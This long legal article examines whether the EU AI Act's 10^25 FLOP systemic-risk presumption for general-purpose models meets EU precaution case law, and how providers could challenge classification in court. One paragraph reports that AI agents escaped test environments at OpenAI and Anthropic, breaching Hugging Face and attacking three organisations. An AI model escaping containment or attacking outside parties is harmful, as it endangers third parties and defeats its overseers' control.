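# Whether the EU AI Act's systemic-risk designation of general-purpose AI models meets EU case law on precaution

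## How a model comes to be classified as a systemic risk, and what follows

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. Among developers of AI models, it places the heaviest duties on those whose models are classified as posing "systemic risk". This classification depends largely on how much computation was used to train the model. Since 2002, the EU courts have held that an authority must have a scientific assessment of an uncertain risk before acting against it. No court has yet decided whether a classification based on training computation meets that requirement.

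The rules bind every "provider", meaning a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. They apply wherever the provider is based, under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with its latest amendments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules. Its AI Office has "sole authority" over the provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

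### General-purpose models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act calls the chatbot that a customer opens an AI system, and the model is the component inside it. The definition in Article 3(63), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies whether the provider offers the model through paid access, free download or any other means. The European Commission's August 2025 notice, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, gives a rougher working test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations.

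A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model over a vast body of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of FLOP these steps take, regardless of how fast the computers run.

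Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the training compute comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, it rises to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days.

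The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. The legal count includes the compute used in every activity meant to improve the model before release, according to *Recital 111* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. (A recital is a numbered paragraph of the preamble that explains the law but imposes no duties.) The recital's examples are pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model after its main run. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy because, according to the recital, it was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The recital adds that the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

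### What the proxy stands for

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...", so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The compute threshold used to classify models as a systemic risk, however, is absolute. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be far behind two years later, even though its training compute has not changed.

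Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in full, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, the line of businesses that build on one another's products. The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the definition covers harm that has not happened yet, which matters for a dispute about precaution.

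The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, autonomous models that their operators lose control of, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. By the summer of 2026, the Commission was also citing cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

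The classification therefore rests on two inferences. The first is that a model trained with this much compute is probably among the most capable. The second is that models this capable can cause large-scale harm. A provider might accept one inference and dispute the other, and they depend on quite different kinds of evidence.

### The routes to the status

Article 51 sets the conditions for the classification and Article 52 the procedure. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition, a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Most models with the status will get it through this presumption. The status follows from the Act itself, so the Commission need not take a decision and nobody need show that the particular model is dangerous.

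Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has planned a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP will usually know well before the run ends that its model will meet the condition, and so must notify the Commission before anyone has been able to measure the model's abilities. Early notification has a practical advantage, because the Commission learns of a powerful model before the public can use it. But according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release, so the compute figure may be nearly all the evidence available at the time of notification. The provider can try to show, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. A later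 section explains how.

A model can also meet the condition without the presumption if a sound technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)). The evaluation can use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and other indicators of ability. A model that matches the leading models with less compute is therefore also covered, and its developer has the same two weeks to notify. The developer has no clear threshold to apply, however, because Article 51 specifies no benchmark or score. The article does allow the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation in which the Commission amends a law or fills in its details. The Commission must also use delegated acts to change the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

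If the Commission "becomes aware" of a model that presents systemic risks and that the provider has not notified, the last sentence of Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model as a systemic risk by a decision specific to that model. The sentence lists no criteria for using this power. It refers only to a model "presenting systemic risks", which leaves room for argument over how much the Commission must prove.

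The remaining route, under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), is designation based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the training data, the number of users and the tools the model can access. It covers models whose capabilities *or* impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a model of middling ability with an enormous user base could qualify. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission says the power exists to capture models with an impact equivalent to the most advanced. The Commission can start the procedure itself or follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. A provider designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

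Who must make the case depends on the route. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must explain why its model does not belong in the class. On the Annex XIII route, the Commission must explain why the model does belong, and under Recital 111 its decision should rest on "an overall assessment" of the criteria. A challenge to the threshold is therefore a challenge to a general rule that the EU legislature wrote, while a challenge to a designation concerns how the Commission handled one case.

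### Duties and fines

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Classification adds a second layer. Under *Article 55* the provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm
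- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains as protection against theft and misuse.

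The second of these is the most open-ended. It obliges a company to look for harms across the whole EU, both before and after release. Providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and explains how to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are putting it into effect.

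Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers that break the rules up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million; at €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model.

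Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk, and can request that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For a company whose revenue depends on one family of models, losing the EU market could cost much more than a fine of 3% of turnover. This is one reason a provider might contest the classification before any question of a breach arises.

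### The precautionary principle and the two courts

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a risk before anyone has fully proved that it is real or how serious it is. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment and do not define it. The courts gave it most of its content, largely in cases on food, medicines and animal feed. In 1998, the Court of Justice upheld the ban on British beef exports imposed over "mad cow disease", holding that the institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a danger to health become fully apparent. The principle also has limits, which companies rely on when they challenge precautionary measures. In *Pfizer* (2002), the judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, but insisted that such a measure needs a scientific risk assessment and cannot rest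 on a purely hypothetical risk.

Two courts in Luxembourg would hear a dispute over classification. Companies bring their cases against EU institutions in the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance when it decided *Pfizer*. It examines both the facts and the law, and most of the argument about evidence takes place there.

The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court, on points of law only, and answers questions about EU law that national courts refer to it. The two courts together make up an institution with a similar name, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 gives that institution "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them, though a company challenging a fine would still start in the General Court. This power is unusually broad, since in most other cases the EU judges can annul a decision but cannot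 replace it with their own.

### Where enforcement stands

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main changes, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, include new prohibited practices and later deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on a system's use. The Omnibus appears not to have changed the classification rules. The Commission's online edition labels each passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and it has no such labels in Article 51 or Article 52. The 10^25 threshold is thus the one that the legislature originally adopted. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI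 Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for them had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Staffing matters for designation as well as for the pace of enforcement, because a designation that has to withstand review in court requires people who can test a model and document what they find.

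On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that they included some developers of "the most advanced" models, and that the Commission had asked how they keep people or AI from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

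Attention then shifted to two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that because the Act exempts research, it may not cover a model that escapes during testing. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

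Uuk's newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask for the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute use. This complaint applies to the presumption because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but the provider holds the records.

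The Commission had opened no formal investigation by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that day, cited a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

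Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Neither a list nor a decision designating a particular model appears to have been public by 6 December 2026, so outsiders must infer which models have the status from estimates of their compute. No provider is known to have challenged a classification in court, though a new case can go unnoticed for some weeks until the EU's Official Journal publishes a notice of it. If the investigations open and end in fines under Article 55, each fine will depend on the model having systemic-risk status, and the company could then have reason and opportunity to dispute that status.

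## Which acts a provider can challenge, in which court and with what effect

Before an EU court can consider whether a classification respects the precautionary principle, the provider must challenge an act that the court has power to review. The main route is the action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), in which a company asks the General Court to strike down an act of an EU institution. The company can argue that the institution lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers, or infringed the Treaties or another rule of EU law. An argument about precaution falls under the last of these grounds.

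The closest precedents come from two other EU laws that use numerical thresholds to single out large digital companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, because of the "systemic risks" they may create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that companies above certain thresholds are "gatekeepers" to digital markets, but lets them argue otherwise. Amazon, Apple and TikTok's owner ByteDance have sued over their designations.

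A company has two months to bring an action for annulment, counted from the day the institution notifies it of a decision or, for an act published in the EU's Official Journal, from the end of the fourteenth day after publication. The General Court's rules add ten days "on account of distance", wherever the company is based. The Commission designated Amazon's store under the DSA on 25 April 2023, and Amazon sued two months and ten days later, on 5 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Amazon lawsuit against European Commission*.

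The act must also have binding legal effects that change the company's position, as the General Court (2026) repeated in *Apple v Commission*. Apple asked the court to annul the Commission's finding that iMessage was a type of service that the DMA covers. The Commission had not designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iMessage. No duty followed from the finding, so the court refused to review it.

| Act | Can the provider challenge it? | Route | Time limit |
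|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act itself | Only indirectly | Plea of illegality in an action against a decision, or a reference from a national court | The period for a direct action ended in October 2024 |
| Automatic classification above 10^25 FLOP | No, because there is no decision | Obtain a decision first, usually by submitting rebuttal arguments | None |
| Rejection of rebuttal arguments, Article 52(3) | Yes | Annulment | Two months and ten days from notification |
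| Designation, Article 52(1) or 52(4) | Yes | Annulment | Two months and ten days from notification |
| Refusal to reassess, Article 52(5) | Probably, if the request relied on important new facts | Annulment | Two months and ten days from notification |
| Delegated act changing the threshold | Probably, if it brings the provider's model under the presumption | Annulment | Two months and ten days, starting 14 days after publication |
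| Commission guidelines | No | Challenge the decision that applies them | None |
| Fine | Yes | Annulment, with unlimited jurisdiction over the amount | Two months and ten days from notification |

### The AI Act itself

The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so the deadline for a direct action against it passed in early October 2024. The Digital Omnibus started a new period for direct actions in 2026, but only against the provisions it changed and any inseparable from them, which apparently do not include Article 51.

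An action brought in time would probably have failed anyway. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act as legislation, which a company can challenge directly only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to that company. A provider above the threshold could probably show direct concern, since the Act imposes duties on it without any further decision. Individual concern is much harder to show. Under the *Plaumann* test of 1963, the act must affect applicants because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else (Burelli 2026, *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*).

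The leading case on legislation is *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (C-583/11 P), in which Inuit representatives and traders challenged an EU ban on most seal products. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court confirms the order of the General Court on the inadmissibility* (2013), the ban did not concern the applicants individually because it was worded in general terms and applied to any trader within its scope. The Lisbon Treaty had relaxed the test for challenging some general acts in 2009, but the court held that this change does not extend to legislation.

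In June 2025 the General Court rejected an argument similar to one a leading AI developer might make, that only a handful of companies train models above 10^25 FLOP and that the legislature knew who they were. Two energy companies had objected to a price cap on electricity trading, citing their size and investments that the cap had devalued. Burelli reports that the court rejected both points because the cap applied to every current and future supplier. The compute presumption will likewise apply to any company that trains a large enough model.

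### Classification without a decision

The provider of a model above the threshold may have expensive duties but no act that it can ask a court to annul, because the model gets its status from the Act itself. The provider's own notification is not an act of an EU institution. Amazon was in a better position under the DSA, which requires the Commission to designate each platform individually. Although Amazon did not dispute its user numbers, it received a decision that it could challenge in court.

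The list of models that the Commission must publish under Article 52(6) would probably not fill this gap, because adding a correctly notified model would only record a status it already had. The position would be less clear if the provider denied that the model's training compute had reached 10^25 floating-point operations and the Commission listed the model anyway. Courts look at the substance of an act rather than its label, so the provider could argue that the listing was really a designation under the last sentence of Article 52(1).

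The recent data protection case *WhatsApp Ireland* might help with that argument. In it, the Court of Justice allowed a challenge to a decision that a board of privacy regulators had addressed to national authorities. De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* explains that the decision was more than a preparatory step because it bound those authorities and set out the board's definitive position. On similar reasoning, a provider might be able to challenge a formal letter in which the AI Office settled a dispute over a model's compute, but probably not a request for information about the compute, because the request would not settle anything.

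The safer way to obtain a decision is to argue under Article 52(2) that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has a decision to challenge. Article 52(2) provides for the provider to submit these arguments "with its notification", so a provider that notifies without them may lose the opportunity. A provider that objects mainly to the threshold would still need to make a serious case about its own model, because the Commission might otherwise treat its submission as containing no arguments.

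### Decisions about a particular model

A company can challenge a decision addressed to it without showing direct or individual concern. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, all Commission decisions under the AI Act are open to review "in accordance with the TFEU", which means under the usual conditions. A designation meets those conditions because it gives the model a status that subjects its provider to the duties in Article 55.

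The Commission is unlikely to succeed in arguing that rejecting rebuttal arguments changes nothing because the model already had the status. Accepting the arguments would have freed the provider from the duties, and the courts generally allow a challenge to a refusal if the refused measure could itself have been challenged. Article 52(3) also attaches a consequence to the rejection, after which the model "shall be considered" to be one with systemic risk.

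A refusal to reassess is harder to challenge. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take a reasoned request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider can challenge the new decision. If it refuses to reassess, it may argue that the refusal merely confirms the earlier decision, and the courts do not allow a company to restart an expired time limit by repeating a request. The provider's answer would depend on the "new reasons" that its request must contain. If these included substantial new facts, such as a large fall in the number of users, the refusal would be more than a confirmation.

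The right to request reassessment covers only designations under Article 52(4). The Act contains no equivalent procedure for a provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption, even if newer models have far surpassed it. The provider could still write to the Commission, but would find it harder to show that the Commission had to answer.

If a provider misses the deadline for challenging one of these decisions, the decision becomes final, and the provider cannot normally dispute it in a later case about a fine.

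### Using a decision to attack the threshold

Article 277 TFEU partly makes up for the restrictions on direct actions. A company challenging a decision can argue that the general rule on which the decision is based is unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging that rule has passed. This argument, called a plea of illegality, would allow a provider to challenge the threshold in Article 51(2) years after the AI Act was published.

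Amazon used this route to challenge the threshold of 45 million users in Article 33(1) of the DSA. The Commission accepted that a company could plead the illegality of that article, but objected that Amazon was really disputing the duties that follow designation, and that those duties had no direct legal connection with the decision. In *Amazon v Commission*, the General Court (2025) ruled that the plea was admissible, though Amazon lost on the merits. The court reasoned that the Commission had designated Amazon's store under Article 33(4) by applying the threshold in Article 33(1), so the designation would "necessarily" fall if the threshold were unlawful.

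The AI Act divides the provisions in much the same way. Article 52(3) empowers the Commission to reject a provider's arguments, and Article 51(2) contains the presumption that the provider has to argue against. A plea against Article 51(2) should therefore be admissible when a provider challenges a rejection. In *Apple*, the General Court added that a provision can have the necessary "direct legal connection" with a decision if it forms part of the reasoning, even if the formal statement of reasons does not cite it.

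*Apple* also set a limit on such pleas. Apple challenged its designation for the iPhone's operating system by attacking Article 6(7) of the DMA, which obliges gatekeepers to make their systems work with other companies' products. The court declared the plea inadmissible because, although the duty applied only as a result of the designation, it played no part in the Commission's assessment of whether to designate Apple. By the same reasoning, a provider could not use an action against its classification to attack Article 55 directly.

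Amazon avoided this problem by arguing that the threshold was unlawful *because of* the duties it triggered, and the General Court examined the burden of those duties in detail. An AI provider would be wise to do the same and challenge Article 51(2) for imposing the Article 55 duties on models without adequate evidence of risk.

A provider has less scope to challenge the presumption when the Commission designates its model on the Annex XIII criteria, because the Commission may consider training compute as one factor among several without relying on Article 51(2). The provider could then plead that the criteria are unlawful, but a plea against the 10^25 threshold would probably be inadmissible unless the Commission had used the presumption in its reasoning.

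### A new threshold, or the failure to set one

A delegated act that changed the threshold would be easier to challenge than the AI Act. It would be a "regulatory act", meaning a general act that is not legislation. Since the Lisbon Treaty, a company has been able to challenge such an act without showing individual concern if the act concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider whose model was trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would automatically have new duties, so it should meet both conditions.

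The Commission might argue that a later decision on rebuttal arguments counts as an implementing measure, in which case the provider would have to show individual concern after all. Recent case law may make this easier. In *Nicoventures* (C-731/23 P), tobacco companies challenged a delegated directive that removed exemptions for heated tobacco products. The General Court had dismissed their action for lack of individual concern, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2025. Burelli reads the judgment as a more flexible application of the *Plaumann* test, although the Court of Justice declined to abandon the test.

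A provider is more likely to complain that the Commission has left the threshold too low for too long. Article 265 TFEU provides an action for failure to act, but the applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue.

A private company can bring this action only if the institution has failed to address an act to that company. A new threshold would be a general rule for every provider, so a company's action would very probably be inadmissible. Member states do not face this restriction. In 2015 Sweden won a case before the General Court because the Commission had failed to adopt delegated acts with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The law in that case, however, set a deadline for adopting them. The AI Act requires a change only "when necessary" to reflect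 the state of the art, which leaves the Commission much more room to defend a delay.

An applicant could rely on the recital that says thresholds "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). But if the Commission replied to a request by explaining why it still considered 10^25 appropriate, it would have defined its position, and the action for failure to act would end. Evidence that the threshold is out of date is therefore more useful to a company in a plea of illegality, although the court may then ask whether the rule was lawful when the legislature adopted it.

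The action for failure to act is better suited to the Commission's silence about a particular model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer rebuttal arguments. A provider that has waited many months could call on the Commission to decide and then sue, since the Commission would address the decision to that provider.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, dated 18 July 2025 in Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, explain how it interprets the Act. They do not bind providers, so a provider cannot ask the General Court to annul them. If the Commission applied a mistaken passage, such as one on how to count training compute, to a particular model, the provider could challenge the resulting decision. The provider could also rely on the guidelines if the Commission departed from them without a good reason.

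### Through a national court

Another indirect route is through the national courts. A national judge cannot declare an EU law invalid, but can refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 TFEU. The companies in the *Nicoventures* litigation also tried this. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *PJ Carroll and Nicoventures Trading v. Minister of Health*, they and a sister company challenged Ireland's regulations implementing the tobacco directive, and the Irish High Court referred the matter. The Court of Justice received the reference in December 2023, and its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2025) upheld the directive in June 2025.

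An AI provider would have trouble finding a suitable national case. The tobacco companies could sue over Irish regulations, but the AI Act applies directly and the Commission alone enforces its rules on general-purpose models. A dispute might arise between private parties, for instance if a customer refused to pay for a model whose provider had not complied with Article 55. Some national systems also let a company ask for a declaration of its legal position. The judge would have to accept that the dispute was genuine and that its outcome depended on the validity of Article 51(2).

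In *Inuit*, the Court of Justice left it largely to the member states to create remedies in their national courts. It recognised an exception where a party can reach a court only by first breaking the law. A provider that can obtain a decision by submitting rebuttal arguments would struggle to rely on this exception.

### Interim relief

Bringing an action does not suspend the challenged act, but the applicant can ask for interim relief under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU. Wolters Kluwer's *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court* lists three conditions for this relief. The case must not appear unreasonable at first sight. The applicant must face serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge must also weigh the applicant's interests against those of other parties and the public.

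ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its entire gatekeeper designation because it feared that compliance would reveal confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president dismissed the request on 9 February 2024 (T-1077/23 R), finding that ByteDance had not shown a real risk of disclosure, or that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance lost the main case that July.

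Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission* describes a narrower request by Amazon, to suspend its duties to publish a database of its advertisements and to offer users recommendations not based on profiling. On 27 September 2023 the General Court's president suspended only the duty to publish the database (T-367/23 R). The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension on 27 March 2024 (C-639/23 P(R)). He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the public interest because a suspension could delay the achievement of the DSA's aims for years.

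An AI provider would probably find it harder to obtain interim relief than Amazon did. Testing models and hiring security staff cost money, and judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. Under Article 55, the provider would give sensitive information mainly to the AI Office, whereas Amazon had to publish its database. The Commission would also argue that the public interest includes preventing large-scale harm.

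For a provider above the compute threshold, suspending the rejection of its rebuttal arguments would not remove the presumption, so its duties would continue. The provider would have to ask the judge for a temporary exemption from Article 55, which is a much bolder request than one to suspend a designation.

Without interim relief, the provider must comply while it waits for a judgment. Amazon waited more than two years, and Apple almost three. The General Court can speed up urgent cases, and it decided ByteDance's in about eight months. An AI model may be obsolete before an ordinary case ends, and the court can decline to rule if the provider no longer has anything to gain. The court might still rule if the provider could be fined for past conduct, or if the same dispute could arise over a successor model.

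### What annulment would change

If the General Court annuls a decision, the law treats that decision as if it had never existed. The institution must comply with the judgment and fill any legal gap the annulment creates, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release on *Amazon*. Either side has two months and ten days to appeal the General Court's judgment. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

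Annulling a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria would remove the model's systemic-risk status, unless the model also qualified by another route. The provider would still have the duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. If the court annulled the designation for poor reasoning or an unfair hearing, the effect might be brief, because the Commission could correct its mistake and designate the model again.

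Annulling the Commission's rejection of a provider's rebuttal arguments would achieve less. The Commission would have to consider the arguments again, but the compute presumption would still apply, so the model would keep its systemic-risk status until the Commission accepted them.

A successful plea of illegality would go further, because the court would refuse to apply Article 51(2) to the provider that brought the case and would annul the decision. The article would formally remain in force for everyone else, but the Commission could hardly continue to rely on it, and other providers would soon raise the same plea. If the Court of Justice instead declared the threshold invalid on a reference from a national court, other courts across the EU would have to treat it as invalid.

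Even then, a highly capable model might still be classified. Article 51(1)(a) would still cover models that a technical evaluation shows to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could still use the Annex XIII criteria. The main change would be that the Commission could no longer rely on training compute alone and would need evidence about the particular model. It could probably find that evidence for the most advanced models.

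### Fines

When a provider challenges a fine, the General Court reviews the finding of a breach for errors of law, fact or assessment. Its unlimited jurisdiction also lets it change the amount of the fine, even if the Commission made no error in calculating it. Article 101 of the AI Act lists the factors for setting the amount, which include the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. If the Commission fined a company €300 million for inadequate cybersecurity and unreported incidents, and the court found only the failure to report proved, the court could itself reduce the fine to €100 million, for example.

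The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine but not over the classification, so they could not decide for themselves which models should be classified as posing systemic risk. They could still find that the provider never had the duties it allegedly broke. A provider classified automatically, with no earlier decision to challenge, could dispute the Commission's compute figure in the fine case and plead that Article 51(2) is unlawful. A provider that had let a designation become final could dispute the breach and the amount of the fine, but probably not the designation.

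A provider could therefore bring the threshold before a court by waiting for a fine, but it would risk losing up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the Commission might restrict the model in the meantime. A provider that objects to the content of the Article 55 duties may have fewer options. In *Apple*, the General Court reasoned that Apple could contest its duties without breaking the law, because the DMA lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission whether its planned measures are sufficient, and the Commission may respond with a binding decision. The AI Act has no exact equivalent, so the provider might have to wait until the Commission required a specific measure or imposed a fine.

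## Whether the precaution cases apply to the AI Act

Once a provider has a decision it can challenge, it must persuade the court to judge that decision by the standards of the precaution cases. Those cases concern antibiotics in animal feed, slimming drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals, and no EU court appears to have extended them to AI models. If they apply, the EU needed a scientific risk assessment before it singled out the largest models; otherwise, a court will demand less evidence.

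### The case for applying them

The broadest statement of the precautionary principle is in the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). Manufacturers had sued after the Commission ordered member states in March 2000 to withdraw the authorisations of medicines containing amfepramone, phentermine and similar appetite suppressants. The court held that the principle applies beyond environmental policy, in "all the Community's spheres of activity", because the treaty requires a high level of health and environmental protection in every EU policy. It defined precaution as a general principle of law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests before economic ones.

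The treaty provisions behind this reasoning are now in Articles 11 and 168(1) TFEU. Under *Artegodan*, the precautionary principle applies to a law on AI as much as to a law on medicines, at least where it protects health or safety. The court applied the principle in that case even though the Commission had relied on it only implicitly.

The judgment also helps companies. The court held that the Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubts about a drug's safety or efficacy, even if the evidence left the scientific question open, and it annulled the withdrawals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the Commission had exceeded its powers, and a mere change in medical opinion about the drugs' efficacy was not enough. On appeal in 2003, the Court of Justice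 upheld the result only on the ground of powers. The definition of precaution therefore has only the lower court's authority, though the General Court has repeated it in later cases.

The Act's legal basis supports the same conclusion. The opening of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, and Article 114, on harmonising national laws for the single market. Under Article 114(3), the Commission must start from a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, "taking account in particular of any new development based on scientific facts". The Commission can therefore rely on the high level of protection, while a provider can rely on the duty to take account of new scientific developments.

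The precaution cases do not fit the AI Act perfectly, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on systemic risk. According to Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), lawmakers added them late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. The relevant sentence of Article 114(3) is therefore the one on the Parliament and the Council, which need only "seek to achieve" the same objective of a high level of protection.

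Many of the harms that lawmakers had in mind are familiar from the precaution cases. Recital 110, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. A model that made it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen would be a real threat to public health, even though the threat began with software. Carey traces the Act's structure to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product safety laws.

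Leonelli (2021) gives another reason in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*. She argues that EU institutions have broad discretion over uncertain risks because they must decide which risks society should accept, and that precaution is an "inner limit" on that discretion. She develops the argument for people who think a measure is too weak, but a provider could adapt it to argue that the Commission cannot claim a risk regulator's discretion without accepting the limits that come with it.

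### What the Code of Practice adds

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk (Safety and Security chapter, recital (g)). They accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research and development when identifying risks.

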